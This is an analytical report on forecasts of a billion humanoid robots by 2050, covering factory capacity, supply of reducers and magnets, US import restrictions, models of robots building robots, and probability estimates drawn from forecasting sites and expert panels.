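Factories take less time to build in China than in the West. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. For a robot factory in China, Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more typical. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, but converting an old one can be much faster. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to make electric cars.

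To estimate how much factory space humanoids need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, the 70,000-square-foot factory where Agility Robotics makes Digit. It makes 150 to 500 robots a year, with a target of 10,000. If it reached 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that a typical car plant makes. Making ten million humanoids a year would then need about 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take around 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

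Finding that many workers should not be very hard, since most of the jobs need no advanced skills. The floor space estimate is less certain. Even 60% of RoboFab's target is at least 12 times its current output, so the floor space actually needed could be much greater.

These delays and the supply of reducers explain the range that Denain and Rivière give for late 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027. Makers would have only about two years of production at full speed. Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable. They expect reducer output to rise fourfold even without a jump in demand, and that would be nearly enough by itself, since it would supply 2 million humanoids. The 5 to 10 million they call plausible requires reducer makers to expand aggressively and several rounds of new factories to open on time. Even 5 million would take more than today's entire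 supply of every part in the table. Going above 15 million would probably also require robots with simple hands.

Even a rise to 15 million a year would leave production far short of Musk's shorter-term forecast. If annual production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to 15 million at the end of 2030, makers would build about 10 million humanoids over those three years. In May 2026 Musk expected at least 100 million within five years, so makers would have to build the other 90 million in about the first five months of 2031. Morgan Stanley projects only about 626,000 humanoids in use in 2030, which suppliers could support without any jump in demand.

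### Could car plants make a billion robots a year?

In his 80,000 Hours article, Todd suggests that car plants could switch to robots, much as carmakers switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg in total, while a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. Todd assumes that half of this capacity would carry over:

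135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

He rounds this to a billion and thinks the switch could take less than five years.

An estimate based on floor space is less than a tenth of Todd's figure. The world's car plants have about 900 million square feet, assuming they make 0.1 cars per square foot a year. If they made 0.09 robots per square foot instead, they could produce about 80 million humanoids a year.

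Weight is probably a worse guide than floor space, because fitting and testing dozens of joints takes time however little they weigh. But estimates based on floor space could be too pessimistic, since humanoids are much smaller than cars and today's factories are not highly automated.

Adamas Intelligence reports that Tesla is converting the Fremont lines that used to make its Model S and Model X cars, and plans to make a million robots a year there. Those lines never made close to a million cars in a year. If Tesla reaches its target, it will show that a converted plant can make many more robots than cars, as Todd expects.

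Parts are a bigger obstacle than floor space. A billion humanoids a year would need 2,000 times today's output of planetary reducers and more than 12 times today's output of magnets. Car suppliers make gears and electric motors in huge numbers, so some could convert too, but many would need new machines to reach the precision robots require. Todd acknowledges that another input, such as a type of sensor, might become the bottleneck, and he asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible the conversion is.

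Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, agreed in a comment on Todd's estimate that wartime production was the right comparison if humans ran the conversion. As he recalled, output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. His "wild guess" was that humanoid production could go from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years.

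That would require tenfold growth every year for five years. Todd replied that manufacturers had not quite achieved this even in the war, when incentives and coordination were probably stronger. But he also thought profit margins of 90% or more on the first useful robots would give companies a huge incentive to expand. If robot production grew tenfold a year for two years and then doubled every year, the pattern Kokotajlo described for aircraft, it would reach a billion a year in about 12 years. Both men expected faster expansion if superintelligent AI directed it, which is a separate argument.

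Todd's weaker claim, that car plants could greatly speed up production, holds up better. Keeping a billion humanoids in use would take only about 100 million new ones a year, and by the floor-space estimate, the world's car plants could make most of those. If half of the plants kept making cars, the other half could still make about 40 million humanoids a year. A shortage of factory buildings is therefore a poor reason to reject a forecast of a billion humanoids by 2050.

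### The American restriction on foreign robots

On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List, which names equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and new models on the list generally cannot get that authorization, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The agencies' concerns included spying, hacking and dependence on foreign suppliers.

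The restriction covers robots that move on the ground, can work at a distance from a human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds. They must also have sensors, a network connection and control software, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains. Humanoids, robot dogs and many warehouse robots meet this definition. Whatever the maker's nationality, a robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The required share rises to 75% in 2029, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

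There are several exemptions:

- Companies can keep selling models that the commission authorized before July 28, 2026, and owners can keep using robots they have already bought.
- The federal government can still buy and use foreign robots.
- The restriction does not cover robot arms fixed in place, or parts such as motors and batteries when companies sell them separately.
- Makers can apply to the Department of War for a "Conditional Approval" until January 1, 2028.

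The commission had exempted some foreign-made factory robots for the chipmaker Intel by October, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. Chinese humanoid makers probably won't get the same treatment. Morrison Foerster's lawyers think a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to win approval, even if it promises to build factories in the United States.

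The exemption for existing models will lose value as robots improve. Until at least 2029, makers can send security fixes to robots already authorized, but the waiver does not cover hardware changes, Sidley notes. An American company could keep buying a Chinese humanoid model from early 2026, but not a later version with better hands.

American makers may also have trouble meeting the 65% requirement. Parts from allied countries do not count, so Japanese reducers would count against a robot as much as Chinese ones. However, Morrison Foerster says the requirement for American parts does not apply to products that qualify as commercially available off-the-shelf items. Sidley does not mention this exception and advises companies to calculate the cost of their components. If the exception covers ordinary commercial humanoids, a company could assemble them in the United States mostly from foreign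 parts and still comply.

Chinese companies make almost all of the world's humanoids, so American buyers depend heavily on them. These companies sell most of their humanoids at home and don't need American buyers for now. In Morgan Stanley's scenario, the United States has only about 6% of the world's humanoids in 2050, so losing the American market would hardly change a forecast of a billion. It could still slow adoption in the early years, because high wages make the United States one of the countries where a slow, expensive robot is most likely to be worth buying.

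## Testing the claim that robots will build robots

The strongest objection to judging humanoid forecasts by history is that robots could build robots. The limits on factories and parts depend on people running the industry. In every comparison case so far, people designed, built and repaired the machines and mined the materials for them, so growth depended on how many workers companies could find and how much each could do. If robots did all of that work, the industry could manufacture its own workforce.

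### The argument

Two versions of it have appeared recently, one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, for the research group Forethought, and one by Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Together, they come to five steps:

1. AI learns to do all skilled mental work as well as people, at a competitive price.
2. AI systems direct human workers, which raises output while capable robots are still scarce.
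3. AI systems learn to control robots well enough to replace those workers.
4. Robots staff the factories, mines and power plants that make robots and everything robots need.
5. Growth then depends on how fast this whole system can copy itself.

If robots really can do all the work, the last step follows almost automatically. The doubt is about whether they can, and when.

Davidson and Hadshar imagine many factories making parts for one another's machines, so no single robot has to build a copy of itself. They expect many of the first robots to be humanoids, because most equipment suits human workers, but they expect later robots to take more efficient shapes. Binder expects robotic arms, self-driving excavators and wheeled machines. Robots could therefore transform industry without anyone building ten billion humanoids.

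The idea that robots will build robots predates the present boom. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold and weighs nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. The tripling looks too high. According to Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* (2026), a plant near the top of a typical American industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. Only about a third of the variation in productivity between plants comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as good management.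 If better-run firms raised output by 20% instead of tripling it, total output would rise less than fivefold. That increase would still be enormous, but it would happen only once, because the number of human workers would still limit output.

### Where the one-year doubling comes from

Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could at first double about once a year. Their preferred estimate compares what factories produce with what factories cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The post gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If all of that added value were new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would need about two years to double their stock. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a year or less.

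Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They raise this to between one and two years because makers would have to build new factories quickly. They then cut this by up to half because AI would replace human mental work, which brings the estimate to about a year.

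*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar payback time and adds that growth in the number of robots need not depend on reinvesting their earnings. With returns of 200% a year, outsiders would invest heavily, and the number of robots could grow as fast as factories could build them until the market was saturated.

Today's robots are far from doing six people's work. A robot that ran for 4,000 hours a year at half human speed would replace one worker. It would take two and a half years to earn back $100,000, and longer after counting maintenance and supervision.

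A more serious weakness is that a factory does not make its own steel, electricity or chips. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026) includes the industries that do, using US government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another. If industries reinvest everything they make,

x = Ux + Wx + gCx

x lists the output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, U lists the goods the industries use up, W the replacements for worn-out equipment, and C the buildings and machines they need. Suppose there were only one industry, which used up 40 cents of its own product per dollar of output, spent 10 cents on replacements and needed 70 cents' worth of machines. It could turn the other 50 cents into new machines, so g would be 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.71 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g, a little under a year.

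| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Full automation, $30,000 robots, factories running at an emergency pace | 11 months |
| Same, with construction delays and costlier mining and energy | 1.2 years |
| Same, with part of the output going to consumers | 2.2 years |
| Production methods redesigned for robots, all output reinvested | 4 to 8 months |

The price of robots has little effect on how fast output doubles, because most of what the system has to copy is other equipment. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories kept their present hours, output would double in just over two years.

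These rates apply to an economy that already consists largely of machinery, metals and construction. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* estimates how long the American economy would take to reach that composition. With realistic construction delays, electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double and then about two years to double again. In a version without delays, there would be 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

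At that pace, building a billion robots would take roughly ten years once robots could do everything, somewhat longer with delays and less if other countries also built them. Morgan Stanley's forecast could therefore still come true if full automation arrived by about 2040, even if humanoids had spread slowly until then. Musk's forecast of a billion by 2036 would require full automation almost immediately.

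Binder acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation will not happen. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculation counters the claim that physical production could never double every year but does not address doubts that robots will soon be able to do all the work.

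### When robots replace themselves

Zaccone and colleagues worked out when a population of humanoids could keep itself going. Robots wear out, so each one must contribute, on average, more than one replacement over its service life. The condition is

P = r × L × e^(f × n) > 1

where r is the number of new robots that each working robot contributes per year, L is the service life in years and n is the number of robots in billions. The feedback term f is positive if robots become more productive as their numbers grow, and negative if shortages make them less so. With no feedback, robots that last ten years must each contribute more than a tenth of a new robot a year.

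If f is negative, the robot population eventually levels off. If f is positive, a population that starts too small to sustain itself could become self-sustaining once human-run factories have built enough robots. For example, if each robot would otherwise contribute 0.9 of a replacement and f is 0.1, the population starts to sustain itself at about 1.05 billion robots.

Zaccone and colleagues also calculated when humanoids could outnumber people. If human-run manufacturing continues along the path they fitted to Morgan Stanley's forecast, there will be 3.96 billion humanoids and 10.19 billion people in 2100. To match the human population by 2050, the stock of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5% a year for 25 years, starting from 10,000. Matching it by 2100 would be much easier if robots began helping to build others in 2050. Each robot, lasting ten years, would then need to contribute about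 1.3 robots over its life.

That figure assumes that human-run factories keep adding robots. Without those additions, the median requirement is 2.1 robots across a wide range of assumptions about service life, feedback and starting dates. The result depends most on service life and least on the number of humanoids in 2025.

None of this is evidence that robots will reach the threshold. Nobody has measured r or f for humanoids, and the 3.96 billion depends on a bank's forecast of a billion humanoids in 2050. If Binder's conditions held, the baseline would be far too low. Its 137 million humanoids in 2040 would have to double about six times to match the human population in 2050, so doubling every year from 2040 would be enough to match it by then.

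The threshold also applies to the whole chain from mine to finished robot as a single process. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that full autonomy would require robots to take over every link, including energy, chips, software and transport. A robot that assembles a hundred others still depends on people if only people can make the gearboxes.

### Skills and the last human tasks

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some remote jobs require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine can do skilled work if something intelligent controls it.

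So far, the mental skills of AI systems have advanced much faster than the physical skills of robots. AI systems now produce original proofs for long-open problems in mathematics, while BMW's humanoids are still slower than people at arranging car parts. Better control would also not fix the hardware problems that Figure AI and Tesla have had with forearms and hands. Binder can reply that robots don't need to copy the human hand, since a factory could mount tools directly on an arm. This reply is good for new factories but weaker for the existing factories that would have to build the first robots.

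*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) analyzes what happens if some physical tasks resist automation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often find easy what people find hard, and the reverse. The paper calls a task a bottleneck if limiting the amount of it would either cap output or make a little more of it ever more valuable. If computing power is limited, people can keep bottleneck work because automating it costs too much. If computing power is unlimited, they are sure to keep essential physical work only if it can't be automated at any cost. The model assumes that physical bottlenecks exist, so it can't show that they do.

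Binder answers that people freed from other work could do the remaining jobs. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This assumes that they could learn the remaining jobs and would move to where those jobs are. But even a tenth of that growth would be enough to build a lot of humanoids. A billion of them at 80 kg each would weigh 80 million tonnes, less than the cars the world makes in a year. The few jobs that still need people are therefore a weak objection to a billion humanoids, but a stronger one to Musk's 100 billion.

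### Machine tools, energy and materials

Binder expects the machine tools that cut and grind robot parts to be scarce at first. The shortage should not last long if, as *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* estimates, the machine tool industry could produce enough to replace its own equipment in about a month, counting what it needs from suppliers.

But an industry average can miss a shortage of one special machine, such as a grinder for precision gears. One reader of part 1 thought that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chip plants are a small share of all equipment, but acknowledged that the tables might not show a problem inside a larger industry. The calculation also assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as the human brain, and published estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of more than 10,000.

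Energy is the tightest limit in Binder's work. The remaining oil would let the economy grow only severalfold, and burning coal on that scale would badly damage the climate. If industry ran on electricity from today's solar panels, the panels and their equipment would take 1.6 years to generate the energy used to make them. The shortest possible doubling time would rise from 7 months to 17.

Part 4 also describes cheap panels that last only a year and could take about ten days to produce the energy needed to replace themselves, including storage and long-distance transmission. They require a type of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale, so they are better evidence about distant limits than about the 2030s.

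The land available for solar panels would not limit the number of robots any time soon. In Binder's design, solar panels covering all of the world's land would supply 6,000 terawatts. A billion robots drawing a kilowatt each would need one terawatt. The factories and mines that supply them would need much more power, and people would object to solar farms long before land ran out.

Mining has a similarly small effect on the long-run growth rate. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Over several more doublings of the economy, mines might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. Binder estimates that costlier metals would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. This estimate is reassuring about common metals, but less so about rare-earth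 magnets, the main material obstacle to building ten billion humanoids.

### Permits, waiting and testing

A new mine often takes more than ten years to open, and much of that time goes on exploration and permits. Waiting slows growth, but less than one might expect. If equipment starts working τ years after companies pay for it, the growth rate is

g = a × e^(−gτ)

where a is the growth rate without any delay. The table assumes that a is 1, which is close to Binder's higher estimates.

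| Delay for all new equipment | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 20 months |
| 5 years | 31 months |
| 10 years | 4 years |

Even with a ten-year wait for everything, output would in the long run double twice as fast as the stock of industrial robots does now. Until the first new mines and plants open, though, growth must come from existing ones, so a long wait weakens a forecast for 2036 far more than one for 2050.

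Binder's fastest estimates assume that AI removes all permit time. They also leave out order backlogs, because a backlog reflects how many customers are waiting, not how long a machine takes to build. Leaving out backlogs makes sense for a long-run growth rate, but a company that wants to open a robot factory next year has to wait for earlier orders to be filled. According to the website *Counting Atoms*, power transformers take 128 to 144 weeks to arrive, and gas turbine makers have orders through 2029.

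Governments could also ban the robots altogether. Binder thinks a ban would fail because some state or country would allow them and become far richer. That may be true eventually, but a permissive country would need machine tools, chips and magnets from other countries, which can withhold them. China's magnet licenses and the American restriction on foreign robots show that governments already intervene in this trade for security reasons.

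Some steps take time no matter how clever the planner is. Concrete has to harden, and a new chip plant has to be adjusted for a while before most of its chips work. Robots also need testing, and running one nonstop for 20,000 hours, the working life in the earlier cost example, takes more than two years. Engineers can find rare faults quickly by testing a thousand robots at once, but they still have to wait to see how a joint wears in its second year.

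One reply is that a fast-growing industry would not need durable robots. If output doubled every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the total for most of its life, so cheap equipment that wears out sooner would be better. However, short-lived robots make the self-production threshold harder to reach. For the number of robots to double every year, robots that last ten years must each contribute about 0.8 new robots a year, while those that last one year must contribute about 1.7.

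AI might find ways around many of these delays, but there is little research on which ones. Epoch AI notes that almost nobody is estimating how long even very capable AI would take to develop particular physical technologies. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the number of robots will eventually double every few weeks or days, partly by analogy with rats, which can double in number in about six weeks. They assume that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as costs halve. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling, they would halve after about three doublings. At the 7% that Unitree's humanoids have shown so far, halving would take almost ten, so growth would still speed up, but much later.

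### How to tell whether the loop has started

Zaccone and colleagues recommend measuring how many robots makers build and owners retire, how many productive hours the robots work, what resources they use, and what share of robot manufacturing the robots do themselves. Those figures would give a rough value for the self-production number:

P ≈ share of the work done by robots × yearly production × service life ÷ robots in use

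Suppose that a million humanoids are in use, makers build 500,000 a year, each lasts five years, and humanoids do 10% of the work of building new ones. P is then 0.25. If humanoids did 40% of the work, P would reach 1, but production would still stop without the people doing the other 60%. If production stayed at 500,000 a year and humanoids kept doing 40% of the work, the stock would level off at 2.5 million and P would fall to 0.4. P overstates how self-sufficient robots are when the stock is growing fast, so the share of the work they do is a better measure.

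That share should cover suppliers, mines and power plants as well as final assembly. Robot arms have helped to build other robot arms for decades, yet their number still grows slowly, because people do most of the remaining work. Better evidence would include:

- The hours of human work behind each robot, from ore to finished machine, fall steeply and keep falling.
- Robots repair other robots and restart production lines without human help.
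- Makers of reducers, machine tools and transformers deliver faster even as orders rise.
- New robot factories open and reach full output in months, in several countries.
- Production keeps accelerating after the number of human workers in the industry stops growing.

Companies publish very little of this. The few programmed tasks that Tesla's robots do in its factories would add almost nothing to the share. To show that the loop had begun, a maker could report each year how many human hours it and its main suppliers spend per robot.

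## Combining the tests into a probability forecast

A forecaster can combine the tests by splitting a headline forecast into three uncertain quantities:

- The *start year* is when humanoids can do a wide range of jobs at a competitive cost.
- The *doubling time* is how long production takes to double after that.
- *Peak production* is the yearly output at which growth stops.

Evidence about robots' speed, reliability and price mainly helps estimate the start year, while comparison cases and the supply of parts help estimate the doubling time. Peak production depends on how many jobs and homes a humanoid would be worth buying for and how often owners have to replace it.

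### A worked case

Suppose makers are building 100,000 humanoids a year in the start year. They may already be close to that rate. China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, though those robots cannot yet do a wide range of jobs. If production grows from A to a peak of M and doubles every D years, makers reach the peak after

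D × log₂(M ÷ A) years

and build about

D × (M − A) ÷ 0.69

robots on the way.

If production doubles every year, it reaches about 100 million robots a year, roughly the output of the car industry, after ten years. Makers have built about 150 million robots by then. If production stays at that level, the other 850 million take a little over eight years, so the billionth robot comes about 18 years after the doubling starts. To reach a billion by 2050, the doubling has to start by about 2032.

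If production doubles every two years, makers take 20 years to reach the same peak. By then they have built about 300 million robots, and they need another seven years to build the rest, for a total of 27 years. Even if they started in 2027, they would miss 2050 by four years.

Morgan Stanley, however, forecasts a billion robots in use, and some of the first billion built would have worn out. If each robot lasts ten years, peak production of 100 million a year can sustain at most a billion robots, and only after ten full years at that peak. With yearly doubling, reaching a billion in use takes 20 years instead of 18, so growth has to start by 2030.

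The table gives the latest start year that puts a billion robots in use by 2050, if each lasts ten years.

| Doubling time | Peak of 30 million a year | Peak of 100 million a year | Peak of 300 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Never | 2030 | 2036 |
| 18 months | Never | 2025 | 2031 |
| 2 years | Never | 2020 | 2026 |

A higher production peak helps because makers don't have to sustain it for ten years, but much of that capacity would be idle once the stock of robots stopped growing, unless owners wanted far more than a billion.

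### Putting probabilities on the three quantities

The probabilities in the next table are illustrative, for readers to replace with their own. Two pieces of evidence helped set the doubling times. A commenter on the Manifold betting question *Will 100 million humanoid robots have been produced by 2035?* noted that Tesla took ten years to go from 22,000 cars a year to 1.3 million, which is a doubling about every 20 months for a product that people already wanted. Driverless taxis may spread faster. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a survey in which the median expert expected their share of American ride-hailing trips to rise from 0.27% in late 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030, or about one doubling a year.

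The last two columns split the overall probability between a future where AI soon becomes good at controlling robots and running factories, and one where it does not. The first future has a 25% chance in the example.

| Quantity | Value | Overall | If AI soon masters physical work | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start year | Around 2030 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| | Around 2035 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
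| | 2040 or later, or never | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Doubling time | 1 year | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| | 18 months | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| | 2 years or more | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Peak production | 300 million a year | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| | 100 million a year | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| | 30 million a year | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Only four of the 27 possible combinations put a billion humanoids in use by 2050. Three of them start around 2030 and one around 2035. Multiplying the overall probabilities within each combination and adding the four results gives a probability of 8%.

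That multiplication makes the common mistake of treating the three quantities as unrelated. Good AI would bring the start forward, lead investors to build factories faster and make robots useful in more places. Doing the calculation separately for each future gives a 47% chance of a billion robots if AI soon masters physical work and a 3% chance if it does not. Weighting those by 25% and 75% gives 14%, almost twice the first answer, although the overall probabilities in the table are the same.

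To see which quantity matters most, suppose the forecaster learned that one of them would have its most favorable value:

| What the forecaster learns | Chance of a billion if the quantities are unrelated | Chance if they are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 14% |
| Production will double every year | 21% | 37% |
| Peak production will be 300 million a year | 21% | 37% |
| The start will come around 2030 | 27% | 51% |

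The start year affects the answer most, mainly because it is so uncertain, but the doubling time has a larger effect per year of change. With a peak of 100 million, starting one year later delays reaching a billion by one year, while a doubling time one year longer delays it by ten.

Other assumptions matter less. If robots last five years instead of ten, the 14% falls to 11%. If makers are already building a million robots a year when a start comes around 2035, the 14% rises by almost three percentage points. That level of production is quite possible, given that IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 in 2030. By the same table, Bank of America's forecast of three billion robots by 2060 has about an 11% chance.

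### Counting evidence twice and ruling out a break

A forecaster who treats each test as independent may count the same evidence twice. Suppose someone starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and decides that the slow spread of industrial robots cuts the odds to 1 to 4, or 20%. If they then divide the odds by four again for the shortage of reducers, they arrive at 1 to 16, or 6%. But reducers are scarce largely because robot arms spread slowly and gave suppliers few orders. Once the forecaster has counted the slow spread, the shortage might reduce the odds only to 1 to 5, or 17%. Optimists make the same mistake when they count falling prices and rising shipments as separate signs of success, since price cuts raise shipments.

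Forecasters also go wrong if they assign no probability to a break with the past. In the example, about 12 of the 14 percentage points come from the future in which AI soon masters physical work. A forecaster who rules that future out would say 3%, one who gives it a 5% chance would say 5%, and one who gives it a 50% chance would say 25%. Much of the disagreement about a billion humanoids is therefore about AI, and more data on gearboxes or the 1980s will not settle it.

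There are good reasons to take that future seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. However, those forecasts were about AI models, which don't have wrists or other mechanical parts that wear out. If robots also build robots, as *The industrial explosion* predicts, production might double even faster than once a year.

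The example is too confident in giving no chance to Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots by 2036. Such fast growth is extremely unlikely, but a table with only three values for each quantity can't show that it is impossible.

### What forecasting sites expect

Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions in April 2026 with Metaculus, a site that combines the estimates of volunteer forecasters. In early December, 16 forecasters expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. On another question, 31 forecasters gave an 80% chance that some organization or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. On an older Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, 19 forecasters estimated August 2030.

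These dates suggest an earlier start than the one in the table, but they are about ability, not cost. A robot that can build a house may still cost more than a builder. The crowds are also small, and people who answer questions about robots may be unusually enthusiastic about them. Professional forecasters disagree too. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger thinks it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030, while Ľuboš Saloky still considers humanoids experimental.

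Exact terms can make a question much easier or harder than its title suggests:

- Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* requires only 1,000 robots of an identical model before January 1, 2028. They must walk on two legs, pick up and carry objects, and act autonomously without direct human control.
- Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* asks about a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave this a 74% chance, up from 45% the previous October. Humanoids already sell for less than that, so the uncertain part is the learning.
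- *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?*, on Manifold, counts only two-legged robots between 1.25 and 3 meters tall, with hands, that can work for an hour without external power. Each must be able to lift a 5 kg box off the floor and walk 10 meters with it.
- *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, also on Manifold, asks whether anyone will develop such a robot before 2030, not how many people will own one. It stood at 49% in December 2025.

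In mid-2025, the median forecast on the Tesla question was 10%, from 151 forecasters. A year later, Tesla was making several hundred humanoids a week. It has probably made more than 1,000, though many of them may not meet the conditions on identical models and autonomy. The forecasters seem to have been too pessimistic, at least about production.

Other crowds may be too optimistic. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covered sales for domestic tasks before 2031. When it closed in November 2024, its 17 forecasters had a median of 4.7 million, with half of the probability between 1.6 and 11.3 million and 1.5% above 100 million. The forecast on a Metaculus version that stayed open had fallen to 3.5 million by October 2025, with 23 forecasters. Even that is more than four times what IDC expects makers to ship for all purposes in 2030. In December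 2025, 19 traders gave a 76% chance to *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*. That forecast is easier to defend, since a few more years of strong growth would be enough to reach a million. But none of these forecasts helps much in estimating the chance of a billion robots, because early sales can't be used to predict where growth will stop.

### What expert panels expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. According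 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, assuming it does, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

If humanoids need AI of that kind, reaching a billion by 2050 is almost impossible. But a humanoid could stack shelves and load machines long before AI outperforms the best lawyers, so this definition is a poor guide to the start year. The panel may also have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its median expert thought that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A new model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

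An earlier LEAP result is easy to misread. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what share of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match. The average share is not necessarily a probability, because someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance might expect almost everyone to choose that scenario if it happens and almost nobody to choose it if it doesn't.

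A panel's median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Anyone who relies on one expert's range will therefore be too confident.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* covers a debate about when AI systems and robots could keep expanding without any human labor, a much harder goal than a billion humanoids. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. That is not especially slow, since the worked case, with yearly doubling, takes a little over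 nine years to build the first 100 million and 20 to have a billion in use. Lee's doubts are mostly about the prototype. Cotra thinks the main thing missing is better AI, while Lee also sees years of work on hands, durability and repair costs. Lee recalls expecting sidewalk delivery robots to be everywhere soon, but six years later they still weren't, although the technology worked.

### What to check each year

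New evidence should change a forecast according to how much more likely that evidence is under one outcome than the other. Suppose the chance of large repeat orders from private employers in any given year is 30% if the world is on course for a billion humanoids, and 10% if it is not. Seeing such orders should triple the odds, which would raise a forecast of 14% (odds of about 1 to 6) to about 32%. A year without them should lower the odds by only about a fifth, because 70% divided by 90% is about 0.8.

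The factors below are judgments of the same kind.

| What to look for in a given year | Multiply the odds by, if it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Several large private employers each reorder thousands of humanoids after using them | 3 | 0.8 |
| Human hours per robot, from ore to finished machine, fall by half | 3 | 0.9 |
| Humanoids in ordinary workplaces need help less than once a shift | 2 | 0.8 |
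| World output of reducers grows by more than half | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Humanoid shipments double | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Repeat orders rank high because a company that reorders has seen what the robots cost to run. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* likewise recommends tracking renewals, hours worked, frequency of human intervention, maintenance, safety and integration costs. Its forecasters had misjudged investors' interest in humanoids. Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, while the robots were still unproven with customers. The table leaves out investment because companies can raise money years before they build a useful robot.

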